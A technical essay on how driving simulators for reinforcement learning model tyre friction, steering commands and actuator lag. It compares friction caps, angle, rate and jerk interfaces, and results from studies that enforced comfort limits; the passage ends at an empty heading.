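Take a bend of 15 m radius, about right for a turn at a city junction, and a dry road with μ = 0.9. The tyres can supply at most 0.9 × 9.81 = 8.8 m/s², so the highest possible speed is

$$v = \sqrt{\mu g R} = \sqrt{8.83\times 15} \approx 11.5\ \text{m/s}.$$

Lateral acceleration in the bend reaches 0.5μ*g*, the limit for trusting the kinematic model, at 8.1 m/s. A kinematic car with a 2.8 m wheelbase still takes the bend at 20 m/s with its wheels at 10.6°, at a lateral acceleration of 26.7 m/s², or 2.7 *g*.

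| Surface | μ | 0.5μ*g* reached at | Grip runs out at | Tightest real turn at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.9 | 8.1 m/s | 11.5 m/s | 45 m radius |
| Wet | 0.7 | 7.2 m/s | 10.1 m/s | 58 m radius |
| Ice, rough | 0.3 | 4.7 m/s | 6.6 m/s | 136 m radius |
| Ice, slick | 0.1 | 2.7 m/s | 3.8 m/s | 408 m radius |

A real car that entered the dry bend at 20 m/s could at best follow the 45 m circle. Half a second later it would be 2 m outside its intended line, which on most streets would put it in the next lane or on the kerb. To stay on its line, it would first have to slow to 11.5 m/s, which takes 15 m of full braking, or 33 m at 4 m/s², the hardest braking on the Tartu menu. A kinematic car that skips the 4 m/s² braking and keeps its speed through a right-angle bend saves about 1.3 seconds.

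Braking and cornering also draw on the same grip. Engineers draw the limit as a friction circle:

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g,$$

where $a_x$ is the acceleration along the car and $a_y$ the acceleration across it. On the dry bend at 10 m/s, cornering uses 6.7 m/s² and leaves 5.8 m/s² for braking, since the two are at right angles and add as the sides of a right triangle. At 11 m/s it leaves 3.6 m/s², and at 11.5 m/s nothing. A driver who discovers an obstacle in the middle of a fast bend therefore has a choice between staying in the lane and stopping.

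The kinematic model doesn't connect braking and cornering. A simulated car can brake at 4 m/s² while it corners at 2.7 g, so a policy trained on the model has no reason to learn to brake before the bend. For real tyres, the friction circle is closer to an ellipse. *Pushing the Performance Limits in Autonomous Racing* (2026), about driverless student racing cars, scales the lengthwise and sideways limits separately for this reason.

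### The friction cap in the Tartu simulator

Sisask and colleagues train their policies on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of drivable lanes. Each episode puts 32 vehicles, from bicycle-sized to bus-sized, into a square 200 m across. Most are moving at the start and the rest are parked, and pedestrians cross the road along fixed paths. The reward weights vary between vehicles, so some drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else and others give it little weight. The team trained two small neural networks of about 600,000 parameters each, for eight to ten days on a single GPU. One network was trained on 630 years of simulated driving and the other on 57.

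Their steering angles are more closely spaced near the centre: 0, 2, 5, 10, 19, 29 and 38 degrees to either side. They had replaced some of PufferDrive's sharper angles because the cars struggled to stay aligned with the road. Even so, for a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), an angle of 5° requires a lateral acceleration of 7.0 m/s², and 10° requires 14 m/s². At that speed, eight of the thirteen angles therefore require more grip than a dry road can provide.

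The comfort penalty in the published reward could hardly have stopped the early agents from cornering at impossible speeds, because it is the same for every acceleration above 3 m/s². A right-angle bend of 15 m radius is 23.6 m long. A car at 20 m/s gets through it in 12 timesteps and incurs a total penalty of at most 0.12, while a car at 11.5 m/s needs about 20 timesteps and incurs up to 0.20. A car would have to slow to 6.7 m/s to avoid the penalty altogether. Between 6.7 and 20 m/s, driving faster reduces the total penalty.

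The friction limit that Sisask and colleagues added gives each vehicle its own coefficient μ, drawn evenly from the range 0.7 to 1.3. Whenever the policy's commands would require a total acceleration above μ*g*, the simulator reduces the lengthwise and sideways accelerations that it applies. The simplest rule of this kind shrinks both in proportion:

$$(a_x, a_y)_{\text{applied}} = \frac{\mu g}{\sqrt{a_x^2+a_y^2}}\,(a_x, a_y)_{\text{requested}}.$$

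A car that enters a bend too fast now understeers and runs wide, and it loses reward if it hits the road edge. Under the proportional rule, too much steering also reduces braking. With μ = 0.9, a car that requests 4 m/s² of braking while steering for the 15 m bend at 20 m/s slows at only 1.3 m/s². This creates a strong incentive for the policy to brake while the road is still straight.

The policy doesn't observe the friction coefficient, μ. A vehicle can take the 15 m bend at up to 10.1 m/s with the least grip in the range and 13.8 m/s with the most. At 11.5 m/s it would run wide a third of the time. One of the two networks has a memory and could in principle estimate grip from the car's recent response. The other receives only the current state, so it has to choose a speed without such an estimate. This uncertainty should encourage caution, and a real car's friction coefficient isn't known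 in advance either.

Half of the simulated vehicles have a μ above 1, the top of Lowe and Guvenç's range for dry roads, and none has a μ low enough for packed snow or ice. A policy for Estonian winters would need to be trained with μ values as low as about 0.1.

The cap also treats the car as a single point with one supply of grip, and this leaves out several things that happen to a real car at the limit:

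- **Yaw dynamics.** The cap doesn't give the car yaw inertia, so within the limit it still responds to a sudden swerve at once.
- **Spin.** A capped car can only run wide. It never slides with its rear hanging out, so the policy never learns to avoid or correct a skid. The skid also affects collisions: a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide that slides at 20° to its path sweeps a strip 3.2 m wide, most of a lane.
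- **Load transfer.** For the Leaf, braking at 8 m/s² moves about 2,100 N from the rear axle to the front, nearly a third of the rear axle's load. The rear tyres lose cornering grip when a hard-braking driver may also need to swerve, and this is a common way for a real spin to begin.

The cap's effect on the final policies is unclear, because Sisask and colleagues don't give speeds for the impossible cornering or compare policies trained with and without the cap. Waymax's kinematic-infeasibility test, which flagged 0.10% of their episodes, ignores lateral acceleration, so its result doesn't show whether the policies cornered within the available grip.

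### Limiting acceleration without a tyre model

Other researchers have used the same idea, which is to work out what accelerations a car can reach and forbid the rest. PufferDrive already includes a simple version. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe its alternative vehicle model, Jerk, which clamps the car's lateral acceleration to a fixed band. The simulator then computes the steering angle that would produce the clamped value:

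$$\delta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L\,a_{\text{lat}}}{v^2}\right).$$

A lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s² would restrict a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase to a steering angle of at most 1.2° at 20 m/s. But such comfort limits don't include a friction coefficient, so they still allow 3 m/s² on slick ice, where the tyres can supply only about 1 m/s².

A more careful version comes from trajectory planning. *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* starts with a detailed simulated car that has nine degrees of freedom and Magic Formula tyres. Its derivation applied 100,000 random combinations of steering, engine torque and braking, held each for a tenth of a second, and recorded the acceleration that resulted. On a dry road with μ = 1, the reachable accelerations fill a shape close to an ellipse with its top cut off:

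$$\left(\frac{a_x}{9.4}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{a_y}{9.0}\right)^2 \le 1, \qquad a_x \le 4.3 - 0.009\,v_x.$$

The second condition represents the engine, which can't use all the tyres' grip. Further constraints trim the corners of the region of allowed accelerations and tie the car's rotation to its sideways acceleration. The planner can then treat the car as a point whose acceleration can take any value inside this region, without computing tyre forces.

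On ice, with μ = 0.3, the region shrank but kept its shape. The random commands no longer spread evenly inside it but clustered around a few accelerations. This probably makes it hard to learn to drive on ice by trial and error, since many different commands lead to nearly the same motion.

*High-Speed Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Using a Simple Dynamic Model* (Altché, Polack and de La Fortelle, 2017) compared a constrained-acceleration planner with one based on the kinematic bicycle model. Each planned three seconds ahead, ten times a second, and drove a detailed simulated car around a course with bends as tight as 10 m. Without obstacles, the constrained-acceleration planner was faster in the bends. Its root-mean-square sideways error was 0.25 m and its largest was 0.70 m, compared with 0.16 m and 0.95 m for the kinematic planner. With obstacles, the constrained-acceleration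 planner averaged 12.7 m/s and the kinematic planner 10.2 m/s.

These figures are weaker evidence for better physics than they look. Both planners aimed for a speed no higher than $\sqrt{\mu g/\kappa}$, where κ is the sharpest curvature ahead, so the kinematic planner already had a friction limit for bends. When Altché and colleagues gave it as much computing time as it needed, it reached similar speeds, but each plan took more than half a second, too slow for a planner that must update every tenth of a second. The constrained model did better mainly because its equations are easier to optimise. The ellipse also came from the same car used in the tests, and Altché and colleagues leave the effect of a different car or surface for later study.

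Racing engineers know such shapes as g-g diagrams. *A Quasi-Steady-State Black Box Simulation Approach for the Generation of g-g-g-v Diagrams* (2025) also argues for them on the practical grounds that a point with acceleration limits needs less computation than a bicycle model with tyres, and that planners built on it converge more easily. But limits found by experiment can depend on the control software as well as on grip. *Trajectory Planning and Control near the Limits* (2026), a benchmark on small-scale race cars, limited acceleration to 3.0 m/s² sideways and 1 m/s² lengthwise because its simple steering controllers stayed stable within those bounds. The same platform could use significantly higher accelerations with software that replanned the speed during the drive.

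An acceleration limit suits a training simulator mainly because it works at a timestep of 0.1 seconds. Wheel spin changes within about a millisecond, so a model that includes it needs around a hundred times as many steps. A dynamic bicycle model without wheel spin is a reasonable compromise. Aertssen and colleagues ran theirs in steps of 50 milliseconds. At low speed, where tyre equations are most delicate, shortening the steps to one millisecond changed the errors by only about 5%. They kept the speed in the slip-angle formula at or above 3 m/s so that the formula stayed usable near a standstill.

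### Why a fitted tyre curve is still an idealisation

A Magic Formula fit describes one tyre in the condition in which someone measured it. On the road, the same tyre changes with:

- **Load.** Grip grows more slowly than the weight on the tyre. The fit for the Leaf's front tyre has a friction coefficient of 1.05 under 3,300 N and 0.99 under 5,200 N. In a bend, the outer tyres therefore gain less grip than they would if friction were simply proportional to weight. A two-wheel model, which merges left and right, misses this.
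- **Temperature and wear.** Cold rubber usually grips less than warm rubber, and a worn tread clears less water from under the tyre. Both can change while the car is in service, and the formula's coefficients stay fixed.
- **Surface.** Water, dust, polished asphalt and painted markings all lower μ, sometimes under only one side of the car. The peak force *D* is directly proportional to μ.

The basic formula also gives only the steady force at a constant slip angle. A real tyre must roll about 0.1 to 0.5 m before most of that force builds up, which takes a few hundredths of a second at 15 m/s but longer at parking speeds. The version for pure cornering ignores braking. A more complete version covers cornering and braking together but has more coefficients to measure.

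A car's response also depends on how its tyres are mounted. To match the Leaf's behaviour on the road, Aertssen and colleagues had to reduce the front tyre's stiffness to 42% of its measured value, mostly because the steering and suspension flex too. Without that reduction, even a tyre model that fitted the test-machine data very well would have made the simulated car respond far more sharply than the real one.

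An error in μ can easily matter more than the precision of the tyre curve. If the road has a μ of 0.7 and the simulator uses 0.9, the simulated tyres have 29% more peak grip than the real ones. By comparison, the Leaf's linear and Magic Formula forces differ by less than 3% at 2° of slip. For training a policy that will meet unfamiliar roads, a crude friction limit with μ varied over a wide range is therefore probably more useful than a precise tyre curve for one dry surface. Spins are the exception, because a policy can only learn to prevent them in a simulator whose front and rear tyres can lose grip separately.

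## Steering and acceleration commands without rate limits

A friction limit restricts how hard a simulated car can corner, but not how suddenly it can switch manoeuvres. Even with the friction cap in the Tartu simulator, a policy can command full left steering in one timestep and full right in the next, and the front wheels reach the new angle immediately. Whether a policy can do this depends mostly on whether its commands set a steering angle, a steering rate or a jerk.

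### Steering by angle

Many fast simulators let the policy choose the front-wheel angle directly. In MetaDrive, the policy outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the simulator multiplies by the vehicle's largest steering angle (MetaDrive, *Action and Policy*). Emerge Lab's PufferDrive documentation lists thirteen steering values from −1 to 1. These are evidently in radians, because the larger angles on the Tartu menu (10°, 19°, 29° and 38°) are multiples of a sixth of a radian. If so, PufferDrive's default menu extends to 57° on either side.

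An angle command always implies a steering rate. f1tenth-gym-jax's *Dynamics*, part of the documentation for a simulator of small race cars, gives the conversion:

$$\dot\delta = \frac{\delta_{\text{command}} - \delta}{\Delta t},$$

where δ is the current angle. The 76° swing that the Tartu menu allows in one step of 0.1 seconds is therefore a rate of 760° per second, or 13 rad/s. Halving the timestep would double the implied rate.

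Some papers describe steering commands as "steering wheel" angles, which makes their size hard to judge. In an ordinary car, the steering wheel turns about fifteen times as far as the road wheels. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) limits this angle to ±0.3 radians, or 17°. If that were the angle of the steering wheel, the road wheels would turn little more than 1°, too little to get round a street corner, so the limit must apply to the road wheels. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses thirteen values from −π to π and says these bounds reflect the kinematic constraints of real driving. That is plausible if they are steering wheel angles, since half a turn each way moves the road wheels about 12°. If the simulator applies the same values to the road wheels, the largest commands turn them 180°,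 so that they point backwards.

### Steering by rate

In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues, 2025), the policy commands a steering rate instead of a steering angle, because large jumps in angle can exceed what a real steering system can do. The paper limits the rate to ±0.5 rad/s and the acceleration to ±2 m/s², which it describes as conservative limits for the real test vehicle. The wheels can then turn at most 2.9° in a step of 0.1 seconds.

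With a rate interface, the policy needs the current steering angle as an input, so Steinecker and colleagues include that angle and the previous command in its observation. The Tartu policies don't observe the steering angle and don't need to, because each command replaces the old angle.

A rate limit restricts how fast the wheels turn, but not how far. *DriveZero* (2026), whose policy commands a steering rate and a longitudinal jerk, caps the rate at 0.8 rad/s but allows angles up to 60°, well beyond what an ordinary car can reach. The wheels can go from straight ahead to 60° in 1.3 seconds, and at that angle a kinematic car with the paper's 3.09 m wheelbase turns on a radius of 1.8 m. The SMARTS simulator includes both angle and rate commands among its many action spaces, so researchers can choose how much freedom to give the policy.

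### Steering by jerk

Gigaflow's policy doesn't command the steering at all. It picks one of twelve combinations of jerk, made up of four lengthwise values (−15, −4, 0 and 4 m/s³) and three sideways values (−4, 0 and 4 m/s³). The simulator adds jerk times timestep to the car's current acceleration and limits the result, which for the sideways part gives

$$a_{\text{lat}} \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(a_{\text{lat}} + C\,j_{\text{lat}}\,\Delta t,\ -4,\ 4\big).$$

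The factor *C* ranges from 0.8 to 1.25 across vehicles, so some respond more strongly than others. The simulator then converts the sideways acceleration into a steering angle, as PufferDrive's Jerk model does, and limits the steering rate to 0.6 rad/s and the angle to 0.55 rad (32°).

Gigaflow trains with a timestep of 0.3 seconds, so for a vehicle with *C* = 1 a single command can change the sideways acceleration by at most 1.2 m/s². Going from the hardest left turn to the hardest right turn takes eight steps, or 2.4 seconds, including one step in which the simulator holds the acceleration at zero as it changes sign.

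These limits also keep the cars within the grip of most roads, even though Gigaflow has no tyre model or friction coefficient. Braking at the maximum of 5 m/s² while cornering at 4 m/s² gives a total acceleration of 6.4 m/s², and a wet road with μ = 0.7 can provide 6.9 m/s².

PufferDrive offers the same twelve commands with a timestep of 0.1 seconds. The table compares the largest change each interface allows in one such step, for a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase travelling at 15 m/s.

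| Interface | Front-wheel angle | Lateral acceleration | Forward acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle (Tartu menu, no friction cap) | 76° | 126 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Rate (Steinecker and colleagues) | 2.9° | 4.0 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Jerk (Gigaflow's grid) | 0.3° | 0.4 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |

The lateral jerk is roughly $v^2\dot\delta/L$ at small steering angles. At 15 m/s, a steering rate of 0.5 rad/s produces 40 m/s³, ten times the largest lateral jerk on Gigaflow's menu. A motion can thus be far too abrupt for passengers and still be well within what the steering can do. Without the friction cap, the Tartu angle menu allows 1,260 m/s³, about thirty times what the rate-limited car can produce.

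### Where a rate limit matters most

At speed, a steering-rate limit makes a modest difference if the simulator already limits friction. With 9.8 m/s² of grip, a 3.5 m lane change at 15 m/s takes 1.2 seconds if the steering reverses instantly. A wheel angle of 7° uses all the grip, and wheels limited to 0.5 rad/s reach that angle in about a quarter of a second. With this rate limit, the lane change takes 1.46 seconds and covers 4 m more road.

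At 5 m/s, the rate limit matters much more. Even at 38° of steering, the car needs only 7 m/s² of lateral acceleration, which the tyres can supply on a dry road. But swinging the wheels from one limit to the other at 0.5 rad/s takes 2.7 seconds, during which the car travels 13 m. With an angle interface, it travels half a metre. A policy without a rate limit can therefore weave between parked cars or around pedestrians as no real car could, even at speeds where the kinematic model's cornering is realistic. *Integrating Vehicle Slip and Yaw in Overarching Multi-Tiered Automated Vehicle Steering Control* (2022) similarly notes that a controller must steer more aggressively at low speed to return the vehicle to its path within a given time or distance.

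### How fast real front wheels can turn

Published steering-rate limits are fairly similar. The last column of the table gives the time needed to turn the wheels through 76°.

| Where the limit appears | Rate | Time for 76° |
|---|---|---|
| *Integrating Vehicle Slip and Yaw*, assumed maximum | 0.3 rad/s (17°/s) | 4.4 s |
| Steinecker and colleagues, conservative limit for a test vehicle | 0.5 rad/s (29°/s) | 2.7 s |
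| Gigaflow, simulator setting | 0.6 rad/s (34°/s) | 2.2 s |
| *DriveZero*, simulator setting | 0.8 rad/s (46°/s) | 1.7 s |
| Tartu angle menu, no limit | 13 rad/s (760°/s) | 0.1 s |

*A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) limits an agent in a racing game to 3° of steering change per step, at ten steps per second, so that it doesn't exceed human limitations. This rate of 30° per second is close to the limit that Steinecker and colleagues use. *Planning and Tracking Control of Full Drive-by-Wire Electric Vehicles in Unstructured Scenario* (2023) limits the front wheels to 0.47° of change per control step, which would be 23.5° per second (0.41 rad/s) if the controller ran fifty times a second.

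Designers chose all of these limits, and several describe theirs as conservative or assumed, so they don't establish the fastest rate a production car can reach. The hardware is probably somewhat faster. Lowe and Guvenç describe an automated vehicle whose steering motor shaft turns at 4,000 revolutions per minute, or 24,000° per second, and note that such systems can steer faster than a human driver. With a typical reduction of about 20 to 1 between the motor and the steering column, and 15 to 1 between the column and the road wheels, the wheels would turn at 80° per second, or 1.4 rad/s, if the load didn't slow the motor.

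In the American government's rollover tests, a machine turns the steering wheels of production cars at 720° per second. At a steering ratio of 15 to 1, the road wheels turn at 48° per second, or 0.84 rad/s. About 1 rad/s is therefore a reasonable rough ceiling for an ordinary car, and the swing in the Tartu simulator is roughly ten times too fast even by this generous estimate.

Fast steering can also be dangerous for a vehicle capable of it. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Navigation with a Clothoid-Based Lateral Controller* (2026) applied step changes in steering to a simulated vehicle at different speeds and found that the path curvature at which it rolled over fell as speed rose. The danger is greatest for heavily loaded vehicles such as articulated lorries, which a kinematic simulator treats as long cars.

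### A comparison of six action models

*Comfort by Construction* measures how much a policy's scores depend on abrupt motion. Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained policies in PufferDrive on 80,000 recorded traffic scenes and tested them on 10,000 others. Each policy controlled every vehicle in a scene for up to 9.1 seconds. The simulator removed vehicles that collided, left the road or reached their goal, and the reward consisted of simple terms for such events. The researchers trained every policy for 2 billion steps and repeated each run with three random seeds.

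The policies differed in their action models. Three of these don't enforce the comfort limits:

- **Classic** commands an acceleration and a steering rate from a fixed grid of 7 × 13 values.
- **Classic (steer angle)** is PufferDrive's original version, with an angle in place of the rate.
- **Jerk** uses the twelve jerk commands.

The other three keep the car's actual motion within limits on lengthwise and sideways acceleration and jerk. **Jerk (bounded grid)** uses a smaller fixed grid of jerks. **Clipped Classic** replaces any command outside the limits with the nearest allowed one. **Adaptive Classic** recalculates the whole grid at each step so that it covers only allowed commands. Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested these three with "aggressive" limits, taken from the extremes of observed human driving, and with tighter "normal" limits, based on what seated passengers tolerate.

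The table gives percentages of vehicles, averaged over the three seeds.

| Action model | Limits enforced | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | none | 98.74 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Classic (steer angle) | none | 98.79 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Jerk | none | 97.68 | 1.16 | 0.53 |
| Jerk (bounded grid) | aggressive | 96.39 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| Clipped Classic | aggressive | 96.77 | 1.68 | 0.80 |
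| Adaptive Classic | aggressive | 96.89 | 1.65 | 0.71 |
| Jerk (bounded grid) | normal | 92.32 | 2.39 | 1.27 |
| Clipped Classic | normal | 92.51 | 2.12 | 1.22 |
| Adaptive Classic | normal | 92.73 | 2.27 | 1.15 |

The two unconstrained Classic models broke the aggressive limits in well over 25% of timesteps. Too much lateral jerk was the most common violation, and lengthwise jerk and hard cornering came next. The worst jerk was 4,513% over its limit, or 46 times the allowed value, while the worst acceleration was 93% over its limit. These policies therefore differed from aggressive human drivers much more in how abruptly their acceleration changed than in how hard they cornered or braked.

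Commanding a steering rate instead of a steering angle barely changed the safety scores. It reduced the violations that one abrupt change of angle can cause, but this rate interface doesn't limit the resulting jerk or lateral acceleration, and the benefit of a rate command depends on the bounds imposed with it.

The unconstrained Jerk model prevented acceleration violations but had more jerk violations than the Classic models, because some of its twelve commands exceed the aggressive limits. It also collided more than twice as often. Its acceleration limits may be part of the reason, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues also point out that learning with jerk commands is harder, since one command barely changes the car's path and its effect appears only later. PufferDrive's short timestep of 0.1 seconds makes this worse, because the distance that one jerk command moves a car within its own step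 grows with the cube of the timestep. At Gigaflow's 0.3 seconds, that distance is 27 times greater.

The constrained policies avoided violations without driving timidly. Adaptive Classic's longitudinal acceleration was between the normal and aggressive limits for about 74% of its driving time, and its jerk was between the corresponding limits for about half.

### Do the safety scores measure permissiveness?

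Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that safety scores from unconstrained simulators measure how permissive the simulator is rather than how good the policy is. In their view, the policies avoid collisions by braking and steering at the last second in ways that a vehicle with comfort limits could not reproduce.

The results clearly support part of the researchers' explanation. Enforcing the aggressive limits raised the collision rate from 0.48% to 1.65%, while the standard deviation across seeds was only about 0.03 percentage points. A collision rate from PufferDrive is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which motions the simulator allowed. In individual drives, the researchers found that acceleration and jerk spiked mostly just before sharp turns, narrow gaps or collisions, as we would expect if their explanation is right.

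But the comparison doesn't show that the avoided collisions required impossible manoeuvres, because the limits are based on human driving behaviour and a real car can exceed them. When the researchers tightened the limits from aggressive to normal, Adaptive Classic's collision rate rose again, from 1.65% to 2.27%, although this step removed only motion that human drivers have produced. Removing feasible braking and swerving therefore also causes collisions, which probably explains some of the first increase.

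*Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) better separates comfort limits from the limits of the vehicle and the road. It converts comfort limits on lateral acceleration and jerk into a maximum steering angle and steering rate for each speed. In its example, friction limits steering angle more strictly than comfort does only when the friction coefficient μ is 0.285 or lower. Above that value, a driver can steer harder than the comfort limit allows without losing grip.

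The number of violations is also too large for most of them to be evasions. The Classic policies broke the limits on more than a quarter of their steps, but enforcing the limits changed the collision rate by only about one vehicle in a hundred. Many of the violations are probably jerky driving, which is hard to avoid with the default steering angles. The gentlest turn is 9.5°, which at 10 m/s requires a lateral acceleration of 6 m/s², so a car on a gentle bend has to keep switching its wheels between straight ahead and a hard turn. The 2° and 5° angles that Sisask and colleagues added make this less necessary.

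Another difficulty is that a new policy was trained for each action model. The policy that collided 1.65% of the time was trained from the start without being able to swerve abruptly, so it could learn to brake earlier or leave more space. The result therefore doesn't measure how often the unconstrained policy would collide in a car with real steering. The comparison is also somewhat uncertain because every policy was trained for 2 billion steps, and the constrained ones might need more.

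Running the unconstrained policy in a detailed simulator, with tyre forces and realistic steering and brakes, would help show whether it depends on motions that a more realistic car couldn't perform. If its collision rate stayed near 0.48%, the abrupt commands would be mostly harmless jitter. If the rate rose well above 1.65%, the policy would depend on those motions and have fewer safe behaviours than a policy trained with limits. Researchers could then examine the scenes with new collisions to see whether tyre grip, steering rate or something else caused them.

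Such a test would need a control, because any policy may do badly in an unfamiliar simulator. The Tartu policies at first made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Replaying Adaptive Classic in the same detailed simulator would show how much of the drop in performance came from the change of simulator alone. Training a policy in PufferDrive with physical limits, such as a steering rate of 0.8 rad/s and a total acceleration of 0.9 *g*, would also separate the collisions that a real car could avoid from those that only a simulated car can avoid.

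### Why clipping fails at speed

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to let the policy choose from the default set of commands and clip any that exceed the limit. This works poorly for steering at high speed, because the largest allowed angle, $\arctan(L\,a_{\text{lat,max}}/v^2)$, is roughly proportional to $1/v^2$. The default steering angles are 9.5° apart and extend to 57° on either side. The table shows how many different angles remain after clipping, for a lateral acceleration limit of 4 m/s² and a wheelbase of 2.8 m.

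| Speed | Largest allowed angle | Distinct angles left, default menu | Distinct angles left, Tartu menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 24° | 7 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 10 m/s | 6.4° | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| 15 m/s | 2.9° | 3 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| 20 m/s | 1.6° | 3 of 13 | 3 of 13 |

At 10 m/s, all six left-hand angles on the default menu become the same 6.4° left turn, and all six right-hand angles become the same 6.4° right turn. The policy can only steer straight ahead or as hard as the limit allows. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this grid collapse. It also makes learning harder, because several commands have the same effect at one speed and different effects at another.

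Limits on jerk narrow the choice further. Suppose the car is going straight at 15 m/s and its lateral jerk may not exceed 4 m/s³. In one step of 0.1 seconds, its lateral acceleration can change by at most 0.4 m/s², which corresponds to a steering rate of 0.05 rad/s. If the available steering rates were thirteen values evenly spaced between −0.5 and 0.5 rad/s, even the smallest nonzero rate, 0.083 rad/s, would exceed this limit.

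### The adaptive grid

Adaptive Classic avoids the collapse by moving the menu instead of the commands. At each step, the simulator first works out which accelerations are allowed next, given both the absolute limits and the amount by which the jerk limits let the current accelerations change. It then converts the sideways range into steering rates with

$$\dot\delta = \frac{1}{\Delta t}\left[\arctan\frac{L\,a_{\text{lat}}}{v\,v_{\text{next}}} - \delta\right],$$

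where $v_{\text{next}}$ is the speed that the car would have if it kept its current acceleration.

Steering and braking interact, because lateral acceleration depends on the speed at the next time step as well as on the wheel angle. A car that brakes can steer slightly more within the same limit. The simulator therefore tests 17 steering rates around the previous one and calculates which forward accelerations each would allow. It then picks a large rectangle of combinations that are all within the limits. The rectangle leaves out some permitted combinations near the edges, but the policy can choose acceleration and steering rate independently within it.

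Finally, the simulator spreads the 7 × 13 commands over the rectangle. The outermost commands lie on its edges, and the middle one repeats the previous action whenever that is still allowed. In the example at 15 m/s, the thirteen steering commands now lie between −0.05 and 0.05 rad/s, about 0.008 rad/s apart, and each has a different effect.

The disadvantage is that a command no longer has a fixed meaning. The same choice may turn the wheels quickly in a car park and hardly at all on a fast road. The policy therefore also observes its previous action and the four edges of the rectangle. Clipped Classic receives the same information, so the comparison isolates how each uses the menu.

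The adaptive grid did slightly better in most respects. With the aggressive limits, it reduced collisions from 1.68% to 1.65%, which is within the spread between seeds, and cars leaving the road from 0.80% to 0.71%. With the normal limits, it had more collisions than clipping, 2.27% against 2.12%. Grid collapse does reduce control at speed, but it hardly affected overall safety on these recordings, possibly because a policy acting ten times a second can approximate a gentle turn by alternating between a hard turn and none. The researchers' hand-built slalom gives some further support for the adaptive grid, which reached all its goals there within the limits, while the bounded jerk grid missed some.

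### Reward penalties and hard limits

Designers can also leave the commands unrestricted and subtract reward for harsh motion. Rothenhäusler and colleagues object that this only penalises violations, so the best policy will still commit one whenever the reward gained exceeds the penalty. Under the Tartu reward, for example, a policy could drive harshly for 25 seconds and lose no more reward than for hitting another vehicle once at 15 m/s.

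This trade is sensible for passenger comfort. But a car should brake uncomfortably hard if a child runs into the road, and a hard limit at the comfort level would prevent that. The extra collisions under the normal profile show the danger of such a limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues reply that designers can choose a looser profile, and that the aggressive one still lets the policy do everything a human driver would. That is less certain in emergencies, since most drivers rarely need all the braking or steering their cars can provide, and recordings of ordinary driving will contain few such cases.

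Hard limits on steering and acceleration rates are better than penalties for preventing motion that the car can't perform. With a penalty, a policy may still earn more reward by swerving, and then depend on a swerve that the real steering won't deliver. The limits should apply during training, so that the policy learns to act early enough. Setting them requires some knowledge of the vehicle, but a cautious estimate, such as 0.5 rad/s for the steering rate, is much closer to reality than no limit.

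The two methods also work together. Gigaflow limits acceleration and steering rate and penalises uncomfortable driving. Steinecker and colleagues limit the commands and also penalise large accelerations, fast steering and abrupt changes in either. One sensible approach is to set the hard limits at what the car can do and use the reward to encourage comfort. The policy can then brake hard in an emergency without learning to rely on steering that its car can't perform.

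## Missing delay and lag in steering, throttle and brakes

A steering-rate limit makes the simulated wheels turn at a realistic speed, but they start turning the moment the policy commands it. In a real car, a tenth of a second or more can pass before the wheels move, and they then approach the commanded angle gradually. The engine and brakes also respond late.

### From network output to tyre force

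In a simulator such as PufferDrive, no time passes while the policy chooses a command, and the command applies in full from the start of the next timestep. A real car keeps moving while the network computes, though choosing the command can be quick. The control part of the driving network in *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs in 3.8 milliseconds. Processing the camera and lidar data takes longer, so the control part runs twenty times a second on stored results from the most recent perception update.

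The command then travels over the vehicle's data bus to the electronic units that operate the steering, engine and brakes. The driving software has no access to these units' internal workings, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Data Driven Method of Feedforward Compensator Optimization for Autonomous Vehicle Control*. A unit may also take a different quantity from the one the policy commands. *Identification of the nonlinear steering dynamics of an autonomous vehicle* (2021) describes a Nissan Leaf whose power-steering unit takes a torque request, so the software has to keep adjusting the torque until the wheels reach the desired angle.

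After the command arrives, the actuator needs some dead time before it responds, and then it closes the gap gradually. The usual model combines the delay *d* with a first-order lag:

$$\dot u(t) = \frac{u_{\text{cmd}}(t-d) - u(t)}{\tau},$$

where *u* is the actual steering angle or acceleration, $u_{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded value and τ is the time constant. Once the delay is over, *u* covers 63% of the gap in a time τ and 95% in 3τ. De Haan, Redi and colleagues (2024), in *Platooning of Heterogeneous Vehicles with Actuation Delays*, use this equation for the acceleration of a full-size test car, with *d* = 0.15 s and τ = 0.067 s. If the controller requests 3 m/s², the car does nothing for 0.15 s, reaches 1.9 m/s² after 0.22 s and gets to within 5% of the request after 0.35 s.

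The tyres then take a few hundredths of a second to build up cornering force at 15 m/s, or up to a quarter of a second at 2 m/s.

The first-order equation is an approximation. *Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving considering Actuator Dynamics* (2018) found that it described the speed response of a real automated car fairly well, while the same test in CarSim gave a response closer to second order, which can overshoot. Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Drifting in the Future*, also needed a second-order model for the steering of a production Mercedes-AMG GT 63 S, because the inertia of the steering rack carried the wheels past the commanded angle. No single time constant fitted the car's V8 engine, because its torque rose slowly at first, faster in the middle of its range and slowly again near the top.

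### Measured values

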